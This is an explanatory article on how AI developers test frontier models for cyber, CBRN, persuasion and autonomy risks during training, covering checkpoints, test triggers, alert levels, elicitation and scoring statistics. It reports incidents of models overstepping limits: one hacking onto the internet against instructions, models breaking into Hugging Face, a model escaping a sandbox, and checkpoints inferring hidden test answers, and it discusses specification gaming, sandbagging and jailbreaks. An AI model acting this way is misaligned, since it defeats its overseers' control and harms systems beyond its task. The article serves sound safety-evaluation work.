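# Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities during training: cyber, biological and chemical, persuasion and autonomy risk

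## What are these tests, and at which points of a model's training can they be run?

Dangerous-capability tests measure how far an AI model could help someone cause harm, or cause harm on its own, if nothing restrained it. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, run these tests on their own systems and invite outside specialists to run others. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on common practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists the dangers at issue: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, advanced cyber threats, and some kinds of advanced autonomous behaviour. Unlike on most published benchmarks, a high score is a cause for concern, and it may lead the developer to add protections, delay a release or stop training.

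A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training adjusts the weights in small steps over weeks or months. At intervals, engineers save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, so that they can resume work after a hardware fault. A checkpoint is also a working model, so evaluators can load it on other machines and test it while training continues. Their findings apply only to that checkpoint, because a later one has different weights and may have abilities that the earlier one lacked.

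### From pre-training to release

Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced on 30 September 2026, went through the same training stages as most current models. The first is pre-training, in which the model predicts missing parts of an enormous body of data, typically the next word or fragment of a word, and training corrects its weights when it is wrong. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), a short public description of an earlier model in the series, lists web documents, text, code, images, audio and video as pre-training data. A checkpoint from this stage continues a text more readily than it answers a question, but evaluators can still test its knowledge with multiple-choice questions or short programming problems. They can learn much less about its ability to finish a long task, and nothing about refusals, because nobody has yet trained it to refuse.

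Post-training turns this raw predictor into an assistant. Engineers show the model examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning) and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. For Gemini 3 Pro, the reinforcement-learning data included multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found the same ingredients in Google's account of Argon, along with filtering of the training data and monitoring during pre-training. From this stage on, evaluators can give a checkpoint software tools and a complete task and see how far it gets. They can also study how it responds to harmful requests and ambiguous instructions. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may still be able to answer them, so testers often use a helpful-only version, which the developer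 has not trained to refuse.

Internal deployment comes next, often before any public release. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model*, Google's engineers were using Argon daily to debug programs, move large bodies of code and design algorithms. In one early demonstration, a team of Argon agents (copies of the model that act through software tools) freed more than 300 tebibytes by optimising memory use across Google's data centres. A model with that kind of access can do damage before it is released, so waiting until just before release to test for dangerous abilities is too late.

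Google then released Argon in steps. Trusted cyber defenders in its Fairwind programme got the model first, and Google also took part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release. Paying API users and subscribers to Google's most expensive plan were to get it next, followed by everyone else. At this point testers can examine the complete product, with its filters and monitoring switched on. After launch, the developer can also observe how people use it.

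Testing at each of these points has a drawback. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024), a report on Google DeepMind's own practice, connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people understand a technology's effects best once it is in wide use, when they have lost most of their power to shape it. Testing an early checkpoint leaves time to change course, but it helps only if someone has found a measurement that is informative that early. Tests on the finished product are more accurate, but less can be changed by then. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that developers must test at several points.

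### Capability, alignment and safeguards

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when it tries. For instance, Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on two sets of cybersecurity challenges. The model solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the older set but completed none of the 13 in the newer set from end to end.

An alignment evaluation measures what a model tends to do. One such tendency is specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the letter of a task but defeats its purpose. For example, a model told to make a program pass its checks might rewrite the checks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on specification gaming, cheating and overreach. Mowshowitz explains overreach as pushing ahead with tasks that are not feasible.

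Safeguard evaluations test the protections around a model. For example, testers try to get past its refusals and filters with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat them, and record whether the answer they get would help an attacker. Google's report on Argon covers this under misuse safeguards, with separate assessments for cyber attacks and for chemical and biological harm.

Results from different kinds of test are easy to confuse. A model that refuses every request for help with an attack has passed a safeguard evaluation, but its ability to help remains unknown. A model may also be able to deceive its supervisors but show no inclination to do so. Google's main finding on Argon, which Mowshowitz quotes, is about ability alone. The company could not rule out that the "unmitigated model", meaning the model without protections, was approaching several capability thresholds (Google calls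 most of its thresholds Critical Capability Levels). This finding is compatible with Google's further claim that the model with its protections is safe to use.

### The four risks

*Cyber risk* is the danger that a model helps people break into computer systems, or does so itself. Attackers and defenders need the same skills. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* says that frontier models speed up finding and fixing software flaws, but that the same ability may make it easier for people to exploit known flaws or find new ways in. A model reaches Google's first cyber level when it can significantly help attackers carry out high-impact attacks, which takes much more than writing simple malicious code.

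*Biological and chemical risk* is the danger that a model helps someone make or use a biological or chemical weapon. Developers often group it with radiological and nuclear risk as CBRN. The main concept is uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than with the other resources they have. A correct answer about a pathogen is therefore weak evidence of danger if people could find the same answer in a library. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind looked for scenarios in which the model could give enough uplift to increase expected harm on a severe scale. It drew on published literature, case studies and expert surveys, and acknowledged that its estimates of harm were highly uncertain because historical data was lacking. It concluded that the model's information was accurate and occasionally actionable, but generally not novel or complete enough to significantly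 help attackers with low or medium resources.

*Persuasion risk* is the danger that a model changes what people believe or do, by deceptive or manipulative means or on a scale no human campaign could match. Google DeepMind had tests for persuasion before it had a threshold for the results. Version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the document in which the company commits itself to thresholds, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research in May 2024, but not persuasion. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a level for "harmful manipulation" in September 2025.

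*Autonomy risk* is the least settled of the four. It generally means the danger that a model pursues long tasks without human direction and that people lose control of what it does. Two abilities worry developers most: doing the research that produces better AI models, and evading human oversight. Google began with a domain named autonomy. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* dates to 17 April 2026, replaces it with levels for machine-learning research and for "stealth and situational awareness". *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, lists "uncontrolled autonomous AI R&D" beside cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, and persuasion and manipulation. Laboratories in two countries therefore have similar lists, but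 one developer's result for "autonomy" may have no counterpart at another.

### Automated evaluation and human red-teaming

In an automated evaluation, software or another model poses the tasks and scores the responses. The simplest form is a fixed set of questions with known answers. When answers are free text, developers use a classifier, a model that sorts responses into acceptable and unacceptable. Weidinger and colleagues report that Google's teams did this while developing Gemini Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models, because human raters could not keep up with the volume and pace of testing. Developers need to check these scores. When Google DeepMind compared Gemini 3 Pro with its predecessor, the automated score for responses to images was 3.1 points worse. Staff then read the flagged responses across the tests and judged that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or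 minor matters. Fixed question sets also become less useful as models improve. *Evaluate model and system for safety*, Google's guide for outside developers, warns that very capable models have scored close to 99% on some of them, which leaves no room to measure progress.

In human red-teaming, specialists probe the model for dangerous abilities or failures and adjust their approach to what it does, instead of asking a fixed set of questions. Weidinger and colleagues describe raters who adapted to Gemini's responses during a conversation and found unsafe behaviour specific to that model, which a list of prompts written in advance could easily have missed. The work is slow, and it exposes people to harmful material, so Google required ethical and legal approval before each exercise. Models can now do some of the probing too. For example, Google DeepMind used automated red-teaming to complement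 human red-teaming of Gemini 3 Pro.

### Development and assurance evaluations

Google's 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models also distinguishes tests by who runs them and what they are for. The model's developers run development evaluations throughout training and fine-tuning to compare checkpoints with one another and with the launch criteria, and they use the failures to decide what to correct next. Assurance evaluations are for the people who must decide whether the model may go ahead. A group outside the development team runs them, usually at the end of a training run or at another milestone, using data the company keeps out of training. That group passes only high-level findings back to the developers. In its guide, last updated in November 2024, Google classes tests for biological hazards, persuasion and cybersecurity as assurance evaluations.

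Weidinger and colleagues give two reasons not to use the same test for both jobs. One is contamination, where test questions get into the training data and the model reproduces answers it has seen. The other is Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Suppose a team finds its model giving harmful answers to 30 prompts, trains it on corrected answers to similar prompts, and runs the test again. The score improves, but the model may have become safer in general, or it may have only learned to handle those 30 prompts and similar ones. The team can tell which only by testing the model on prompts that played no part in the correction.

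This problem arises even if nobody trains on the test. Suppose twenty checkpoints would each break the rules on 10% of all prompts of a certain type, and each is tested on 100 such prompts. The measured rates would vary by chance around 10%, with a standard deviation of three percentage points (the square root of 0.1 × 0.9 / 100). If the chance errors are independent, the lowest of the twenty rates will be about 4 or 5% on average. A team that picks that checkpoint and reports its score would, in good faith, report about half the true rate. On new prompts, the checkpoint would break the rules about 10% of the time.

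In tests for dangerous capabilities, leaked answers make a model look more capable than it is, while refusal training on the test prompts makes it look less capable. Using a separate group of testers does not permanently solve this problem, because every finding they pass back gives the builders something to optimize for. This is presumably why Google limits the feedback to generalities. Weidinger and colleagues use "arm's-length" to describe separation between groups within one company. Google counts tests by independent outside experts as a separate category.

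Google DeepMind's later use of the two terms has been uneven. In April 2025, when critics asked why Gemini 2.5 Pro had been released without a model card, a company spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the model had undergone both "development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before release. Seven months later, the Gemini 3 Pro model card listed training and development evaluations, human red-teaming, automated red-teaming, and ethics and safety reviews, as well as tests under the Frontier Safety Framework. The card did not use the word "assurance", though it described the list as incomplete. In February 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* referred readers back to this account.

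Much of the substance of assurance testing survived under other names. The human red-teamers for Gemini 3 Pro were outside the development team and gave it only high-level findings, two features that had earlier defined assurance testing. The development results in the model card come from automated scoring and cover content safety, tone and needless refusals. Google DeepMind reports its tests on weapons, cyber attacks, manipulation and machine-learning research in a separate part on frontier safety. But it does not state in the card that the development team had never seen the prompts in those frontier tests, and assurance results were independent evidence because their prompts were held out.

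Google DeepMind updated the model card for Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026, according to its index of *Model cards*. Mowshowitz summarises the methods as training and deployment evaluations, human and automated red-teaming, and ethics and safety reviews. This is nearly the same list as the year before, but because it is a paraphrase, it doesn't prove that Google has retired the older term. The separate safety report is 217 pages long, compared with 14 for the card, and has sections on independent external testing for CBRN, cybersecurity and manipulation.

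## Why test before training is finished, and how often?

Safety reports like the one on Argon come out with the finished model, but a model can do harm before then. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that staff had begun to use on a limited scale. It failed in new ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to it. In one case, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Companies also use internal models to help build and monitor later ones, so a model that quietly distorted its developers' experiments could do lasting damage even if it were never released.

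Some dangers arise even if a model is never deployed. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) used the term "containment risks" for those that come from merely possessing a powerful model, such as the theft of its weights. A checkpoint is a set of files, so a thief can steal it before release and someone else can finish the post-training. Anthropic therefore counted a model as having a dangerous ability if further post-training could bring that ability out for less than 1% of the total training cost. Reinforcement learning adds another risk, because the model runs commands and uses software tools over more attempts than people can watch individually. A developer needs to know how good a model is at breaking into computers before giving it those tools.

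Protections also take time to build. OpenAI noted in its first set of capability thresholds, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), that measures such as stronger security need adequate lead time. If a developer discovers a dangerous ability only in the final model, it must either shelve the model for months or go ahead with protections that aren't ready. Late testing also weakens promises to stop development. The second version of the framework, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model that reaches the highest capability level, "Critical", until it has specified adequate safeguards, but if nobody tests the model before the end of the training run, most of that development is already over.

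### The case against constant testing

Thorough tests are expensive and slow. OpenAI's deeper tests include expert red-teaming, outside assessments and wet-lab studies (experiments at a laboratory bench). By the time such a study ends, training may have moved on, so the result applies to a checkpoint that nobody uses any more. Pausing the run for the result would delay the model and leave costly computers idle. Testing can also be dangerous. The OpenAI models that broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a cyber test with their guardrails removed.

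The evidence from an unfinished model can also be weak. An early checkpoint that fails a long task may lack the dangerous ability, or it may not have learned to use the tools yet. A low score is therefore little reassurance about the finished model, though a high score is still a warning. Evaluators can briefly train the checkpoint further to find out why it failed, but this adds to the cost.

These are good reasons not to run every test on every checkpoint, and no major developer promises to. Developers usually run simple automated tests often and use the results to decide when to run more resource-intensive ones. OpenAI calls these "scalable evaluations" and "deep dives". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, includes Microsoft's policy. Microsoft runs a "leading indicator assessment" during pre-training,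 after pre-training and before deployment, and then does a deeper assessment only of models with frontier capabilities. The weakness of this approach is that if the initial test misses an ability, the developer won't run the deeper one.

### What sets off a test

Developers at first tied many of their tests to effective compute, which is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), using three times as much computation with algorithms three times as efficient is a ninefold "effective scaleup".

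In 2023 OpenAI promised to test its models before, during and after training, "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change". At a minimum, this meant testing whenever there was "a >2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough". In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz quotes a firmer summary from the company, with evaluations "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs".

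Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which METR quotes, required a comprehensive assessment once a model was "notably more capable" than the last model assessed this way, meaning that it had at least four times the effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, unless the officer responsible for the policy decided otherwise.

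| Policy | What sets off a test or assessment |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than a doubling of effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | A sixfold increase in effective compute |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A planned release of a frontier model, or a major new internal agent; a checkpoint during development if forecasts point to a severe risk |
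| Anthropic, May 2025 | A fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of other improvements |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The first external release; later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |
| Microsoft | Set stages of training, and at least every six months |
| Naver | Every three months, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold |

Testing at fixed multiples of training computation leaves longer gaps between tests than it may seem to. Suppose a training run lasts four months and uses computation at a constant rate, with no change of algorithm. The last doubling takes two months, the last fourfold increase takes three, and the last sixfold increase takes about three months and ten days. These gaps come at the end of the run, when the model is most capable.

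Reinforcement learning causes a more serious problem for such rules. Suppose a model's pre-training uses 100 units of computation and its reinforcement learning uses 10. Doubling the reinforcement learning raises the total by only 9%, from 110 to 120. The model may have become much better at long tasks, but the increase would not reach any of the three multiples that trigger a test. In principle, the adjustment for better algorithms should capture the gain, but someone would first have to work out how much ordinary training the extra reinforcement learning was equivalent to. Anthropic acknowledged in version 2.2 that it had no metric for improvements of this kind, which is why it counted them in calendar months.

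OpenAI's 2025 framework contains no multiple. The company did not list the removal among its key changes, but it wrote that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* adds that models now improve "sometimes without major new training runs", and gives this as a reason for automated tests that can run more often. A count of doublings would miss these improvements, which is probably why OpenAI dropped it. Instead, OpenAI will now bring a checkpoint under the framework before release if its forecasts and threat models justify doing so. The weakness of this approach is that forecasting a model's abilities depends on having tested something similar recently. It is also much harder for an outsider with access to the records to check whether a forecast should have prompted a test than whether a test took place at each doubling.

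Google DeepMind made a similar change in version 3.0. It may run automated tests after a pre-training or post-training run ends, and it carries out a further risk assessment when the tests reveal a material change.

Anthropic has moved towards a calendar-based schedule. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, introduced Risk Reports, which appear every three to six months according to AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports, external review*. The same article links the revision to growing uncertainty about when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. In version 3.4, effective from 8 July 2026, Anthropic wrote that it could not yet specify in detail which evaluations would settle that question. Developers can follow a calendar rule without measuring effective compute, but if progress speeds up, models will improve more in each three-month interval.

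### Alert levels

Test results have to arrive while there is still time to act on them. Developers can arrange this by setting an alert level, a score well below the dangerous one, at which they start preparing. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to use routine tests to establish that a model was "sufficiently far below" the policy's thresholds. Magic, a company that builds coding models, chose a score of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public programming benchmark. If a model exceeds that score at the end of a training run, Magic commits to putting a full set of dangerous-capability tests in place before substantial further development. The *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for companies whose models are not yet among the most capable, sets "Pre-Hazard Thresholds" on simple benchmarks. These thresholds are conservative because such benchmarks are only a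 rough guide to danger. Companies that adopt the template also work out scaling laws, which relate training compute to scores, to forecast when their models would exceed the thresholds.

How far below is far enough? An invented example shows what the answer depends on. Let the alarm level be

A = T − g(D + L) − m

where T is the score at which the model becomes dangerous and g is the number of points it gains with each doubling of effective compute. D is the number of doublings between tests, L is the number that pass while the company builds its safeguards, and m is a margin for error. With T = 50, g = 6, D = 2, L = 3 and m = 5, the alarm level is 50 − 6 × 5 − 5 = 15.

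An alarm at 15 leaves little room to spare, even though the danger begins at 50. A model that scores 14 passes the test. At the next test, two doublings later, it scores 26 and sets off the alarm. The company then starts work on its safeguards, which take three more doublings to finish, and by then the model has reached 44. If the test has understated its ability by the full five points, its true level is 49, just below the threshold.

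If the company had allowed for the time needed to build safeguards but forgotten the gap between tests, it would have set the alarm at 50 − 18 − 5 = 27. A model that scored 26 would pass, then reach 38 by the next test and 56 by the time the safeguards were ready. By then it would have been dangerous for a whole doubling without adequate protection.

More frequent testing allows the alarm level to be set higher. In the example, the level rises from 15 to 21 with one test per doubling, and falls to roughly 11.5 with one test per sixfold increase (about 2.6 doublings). Having the safeguards ready before the alarm helps more, because L is then zero and the level rises to 33. OpenAI takes a similar approach in its 2025 framework, committing to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

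L is the time needed to build the safeguards, measured in doublings of effective compute. If the safeguards take six months and effective compute doubles every two months, L is 3, as in the example. If faster research cuts the doubling time to one month, L becomes 6 and the alarm level falls to 50 − 6 × 8 − 5 = −3. Every model would then set off the alarm on a test with no negative scores, so the company would have to build the safeguards before training the model.

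All this assumes that scores rise steadily. Abilities can appear suddenly, so a value of g taken from past models may be too low just when it matters. The margin m has to cover this error, along with sampling error and any failure to bring out the model's full ability. A larger margin is safer but produces more false alarms, and people may start to ignore the alarms if every model triggers one.

### Perplexity as a common yardstick

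In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should publish how well their models predict text, so that models can be compared without counting their compute. He also proposed that developers agree on limits based on this and other measurements, and hold development at a limit until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to go further. One milestone might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

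Perplexity comes from the prediction task used in pre-training. The model reads a text it has not seen before and assigns a probability to each possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

A lower log-perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a log-perplexity of 0.76 means the model's average uncertainty is about the same as in a choice between 2.1 equally likely tokens.

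OpenAI measures this on its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model that scored about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He does not know what they will be, and he says nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

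Perplexity has two advantages as a trigger for tests during pre-training. Engineers can calculate it for every checkpoint with little compute, and it directly reflects improvements in algorithms, so nobody has to convert them into an equivalent amount of compute. A fall in perplexity doesn't show which ability will come next, so it is a reason to run the whole set of tests and can't replace any of them. The text used to measure perplexity also matters, because a model could learn a lot of biology without becoming much better at predicting OpenAI's code.

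Comparing companies is harder because developers divide text into tokens in different ways, and a long token is usually harder to predict than a short one. Microsoft avoided this problem because it uses the same tokenizer (the program that divides up the text) as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. According to Mowshowitz's account of the debate, Microsoft reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested that other companies might report bits per byte, which divides the total prediction error by the length of the text in bytes, so the size of the tokens no longer matters. They would still need a common test set that none of them had trained on.

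The more basic problem is that perplexity measures only pre-training. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically increases a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that in OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. In that time, OpenAI had turned to reasoning models and made most of its progress in post-training. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model that scored close to the later GPT-5.5. A company that tested only when perplexity fell would have had little reason to test the other models in between. A limit based on perplexity alone would also encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, because those gains wouldn't count toward the limit.

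Pachocki asks for "other measurements" alongside perplexity but has not specified them. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he also set no first limit and no date. For now, perplexity is best used as one of several triggers for testing during pre-training, but once reinforcement learning begins, developers need regular tests of what the model can do.

### What the law requires

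The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a duty to test during training. It is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. In the passages METR reproduces, signatories commit to assessing risks throughout a model's life. They run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points they may define by time, training compute, stage of development or user access. They must carry out a full assessment before the model goes on the market, and again if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the case for its safety has been materially undermined. They must also send the regulator updated reports on their most capable models on the market at least every six months.

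The Code does not set a maximum gap between trigger points. It does have something like an alert level, because signatories must act before they proceed if it is reasonably foreseeable that a risk will soon become unacceptable.

The duties in American state laws apply mainly to release and internal use. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, has nearly identical language on internal use. It requires developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use and to review their protections when they decide to use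 a model extensively in-house.

None of these provisions requires a test at a particular point in training. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, told Transformer that the laws set no minimum standard for the safety practices themselves. From January 2028, Illinois will require outside auditors to check that developers follow their own safety plans, but the auditors will not judge whether the plans are any good, so a company could pass the audit even if its plan included no tests during training.

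## How is an unfinished model tested, step by step?

Suppose a developer is three months into a four-month training run, and its rules require a test at this point. An evaluation team prepares a copy of the newest checkpoint, gives it tasks, scores the results and compares them with those of earlier checkpoints. If the score is near or above the alarm level, the team calls in experts.

### Choosing the checkpoint

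The newest checkpoint is the obvious one to test, but it may look weaker than it should for the amount of training it has had. During pre-training, engineers typically follow a learning-rate schedule that adjusts the weights in smaller and smaller steps towards the end. A checkpoint from the middle of the run has missed the small final steps, which often improve a model noticeably. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models trained on 20 billion and 40 billion tokens, each with a complete schedule, with checkpoints saved at the same token counts during a 160-billion-token run. The checkpoints performed worse than the models that had completed their schedules. Evaluators can reduce this error by completing the schedule on a copy of the checkpoint, which takes some extra computation.

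Scores also fluctuate between neighbouring checkpoints in ways that don't last. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), grammar test scores varied between checkpoints from a single run by more than the few-point differences the researchers were looking for, so they averaged over several checkpoints. An average could hide a dangerous ability that only the newest checkpoint has, so evaluators of such abilities also need each checkpoint's score.

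Anthropic tests several checkpoints, which it calls snapshots, during training. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, the company bases its final decision on both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. The Frontier Model Forum says some developers are exploring another approach, in which they test a checkpoint close to the final one, then use automated measurements to check that later changes stay within acceptable limits. The Forum considers these techniques unreliable so far, so developers who use them have to leave a wide margin for changes in ability.

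### Preparing it for the test

A checkpoint from pre-training only continues text, so it may respond to a question by writing more questions. Evaluators can put several solved examples before the real question to make an answer the most likely continuation (few-shot prompting). On a multiple-choice test, they can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers without generating a reply. They can also measure the model's perplexity on scientific or technical texts, which the Frontier Model Forum recommends as an early measure before ordinary benchmarks become useful.

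These methods are of little use for testing a model on long tasks with software tools. Evaluators usually have to tune the checkpoint lightly on examples of instructions and tool use first, and this may change what they are trying to measure. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), researchers trained pre-training checkpoints further in mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning lowered their scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left those scores almost unchanged. Evaluators can check for such losses by giving the checkpoint the same simple questions before and after tuning.

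A checkpoint from reinforcement learning can usually follow instructions and use tools already. The main problem is that it may refuse dangerous tasks, so evaluators use a helpful-only version. For example, refusals lowered Mythos 5.1's scores in red-teaming, in uplift trials and on some automated biology tests, so Anthropic took several of the results from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Even that snapshot occasionally refused or underperformed. A helpful-only version also isn't always stronger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for both versions on two tests of biological prediction. The helpful-only version scored slightly lower on one (0.35 against 0.40) and slightly higher on the other (0.45 against 0.42).

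Evaluators can also correct a score for refusals, but the result depends on how they do it. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63% correctly. About 27% of its responses were refusals or safe but incomplete answers. OpenAI counts these as correct, which gives an upper bound of 90%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested the same model, excludes refused questions when it scores its own tests, and its method would give 86% here. The raw score is well below OpenAI's alarm level of 80% for this test, but both corrected scores are above it.

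### Bringing out its full ability

A tester who asks a model once, in plain words, learns roughly what a careless user would get from it. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, the template with the pre-hazard thresholds, calls for testers to try as hard as a malicious person with the weights and code might. That can include fine-tuning the model for harmful tasks, having several copies work together, and building the best available scaffold, which is software that lets a model plan, call tools and try again. OpenAI tests with its strongest settings and best scaffolds, and would add fine-tuning if it intended to release the weights. It still treats each result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people may find better methods later.

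When a model scores low, testers need to find out why. The Frontier Model Forum advises them to distinguish three causes: faults that are easy to fix, such as a bad prompt; limits that some attackers could overcome; and real limits of the model. Testers can often tell these apart by reading transcripts of failed attempts. Suppose a checkpoint solves 20 of 100 tasks, and 15 of the failures happened because a tool misread the model's commands. Fixing the tool could raise the score to as much as 35 without any change to the model.

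Reading every transcript takes too long, so developers have other models read some of them. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's description of one such check. The company randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a helpful-only snapshot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then checked them for refusals, low helpfulness and deliberate inaccuracy, which can be a sign of sandbagging.

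Companies publish very different amounts about their elicitation. In a 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on the risks of powerful technology, found that Anthropic and OpenAI had described their tools and tested helpful-only models, but neither had reported fine-tuning a model for the task. The institute found no mention of these methods from Google DeepMind or Meta, and no reported tests from DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI. A company may do more than it reports, but leaving out fine-tuning matters especially for checkpoints, because a thief who had the weights could fine-tune the model.

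### The isolated environment

The checkpoint works on its tasks in a sandbox, an isolated set of files, programs and permissions. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model gets a data set, a container without graphics processors, Python and web search. A sandbox has to protect other computers from the model and keep the model from seeing the test answers. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, the model exploited a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity.

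Sometimes a model can learn withheld information from the test environment without breaking into anything. In one OpenAI test, only one of five candidate proteins worked, but the model was not told how many did. Some interim checkpoints inferred the number from a setting in the test software whose name included "single_true". OpenAI noticed this in the transcripts and retired the test partly for this reason. The company also made its sandboxes stricter after the Hugging Face incident.

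### Repeated attempts

A language model's output is partly random, so it may fail at a task and then succeed at the same one. An attacker can try repeatedly, so testers need to as well. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 46% in 12 attempts and 79% in 30. Evaluators call this measure pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI reported pass@12 on its cyber challenges and Anthropic reported pass@30. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because a model could score higher just by having more attempts.

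The average success rate does not determine pass@k. Suppose a model's average success rate over 100 tasks is 5%. If it has a 5% chance on every task, pass@12 is 46%. If it always solves five of the tasks and never solves the rest, pass@12 is 5%. Evaluators therefore calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results.

They usually make more attempts than k, to get a steadier estimate. If n attempts at a task include c successes, the standard estimator is

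pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures. If there are fewer than k failures, no such group exists and the estimate is 1. With 50 attempts and 2 successes, the estimate for pass@12 is 43%. Putting the observed rate of 4% into the simpler formula gives 39%, because that method is biased downwards on average.

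Pass@k suits tasks where the attacker can tell when an attempt has worked, as a hacker usually can. But a novice given twelve different sets of laboratory instructions may be unable to pick out the right one. For multiple-choice questions on biology, OpenAI instead reported consensus@32, which takes the most common of 32 answers, so an occasional lucky answer doesn't raise the score.

An early checkpoint may fail every attempt at a very hard task, so pass@k stays at zero even as the model improves. Partial credit shows this progress. ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, has 16 intermediate results for each flaw, and OpenAI counts how many the model achieves over five attempts.

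### Reading the score

If the checkpoint solves 20 of 100 tasks with one attempt at each, the standard error is the square root of 0.2 × 0.8 / 100, or 4 percentage points. The true rate on tasks of this kind could easily be anywhere from about 12% to 28%. Extra attempts at the same tasks give a more precise measure of how the model does on those tasks, but evaluators need more tasks to find out whether the original ones were typical.

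This matters when the score is close to the alarm level, which was 15% in the earlier example. A checkpoint whose true rate is 18% should set off the alarm, but it will score below 15% about 18% of the time with 100 tasks and about 5% of the time with 400.

Comparing a new checkpoint with an earlier one is more precise if both attempt the same tasks. Suppose the earlier checkpoint solved 20 of 100 tasks and the new one solves 28. If they attempted two separate sets, the standard error of the 8-point gain is 6 points, so chance could easily explain it. If they attempted the same set, evaluators can look at the tasks on which the result changed. If the new checkpoint solves 12 that the earlier one failed and fails 4 that the earlier one solved, the standard error of the gain falls to 3.9 points.

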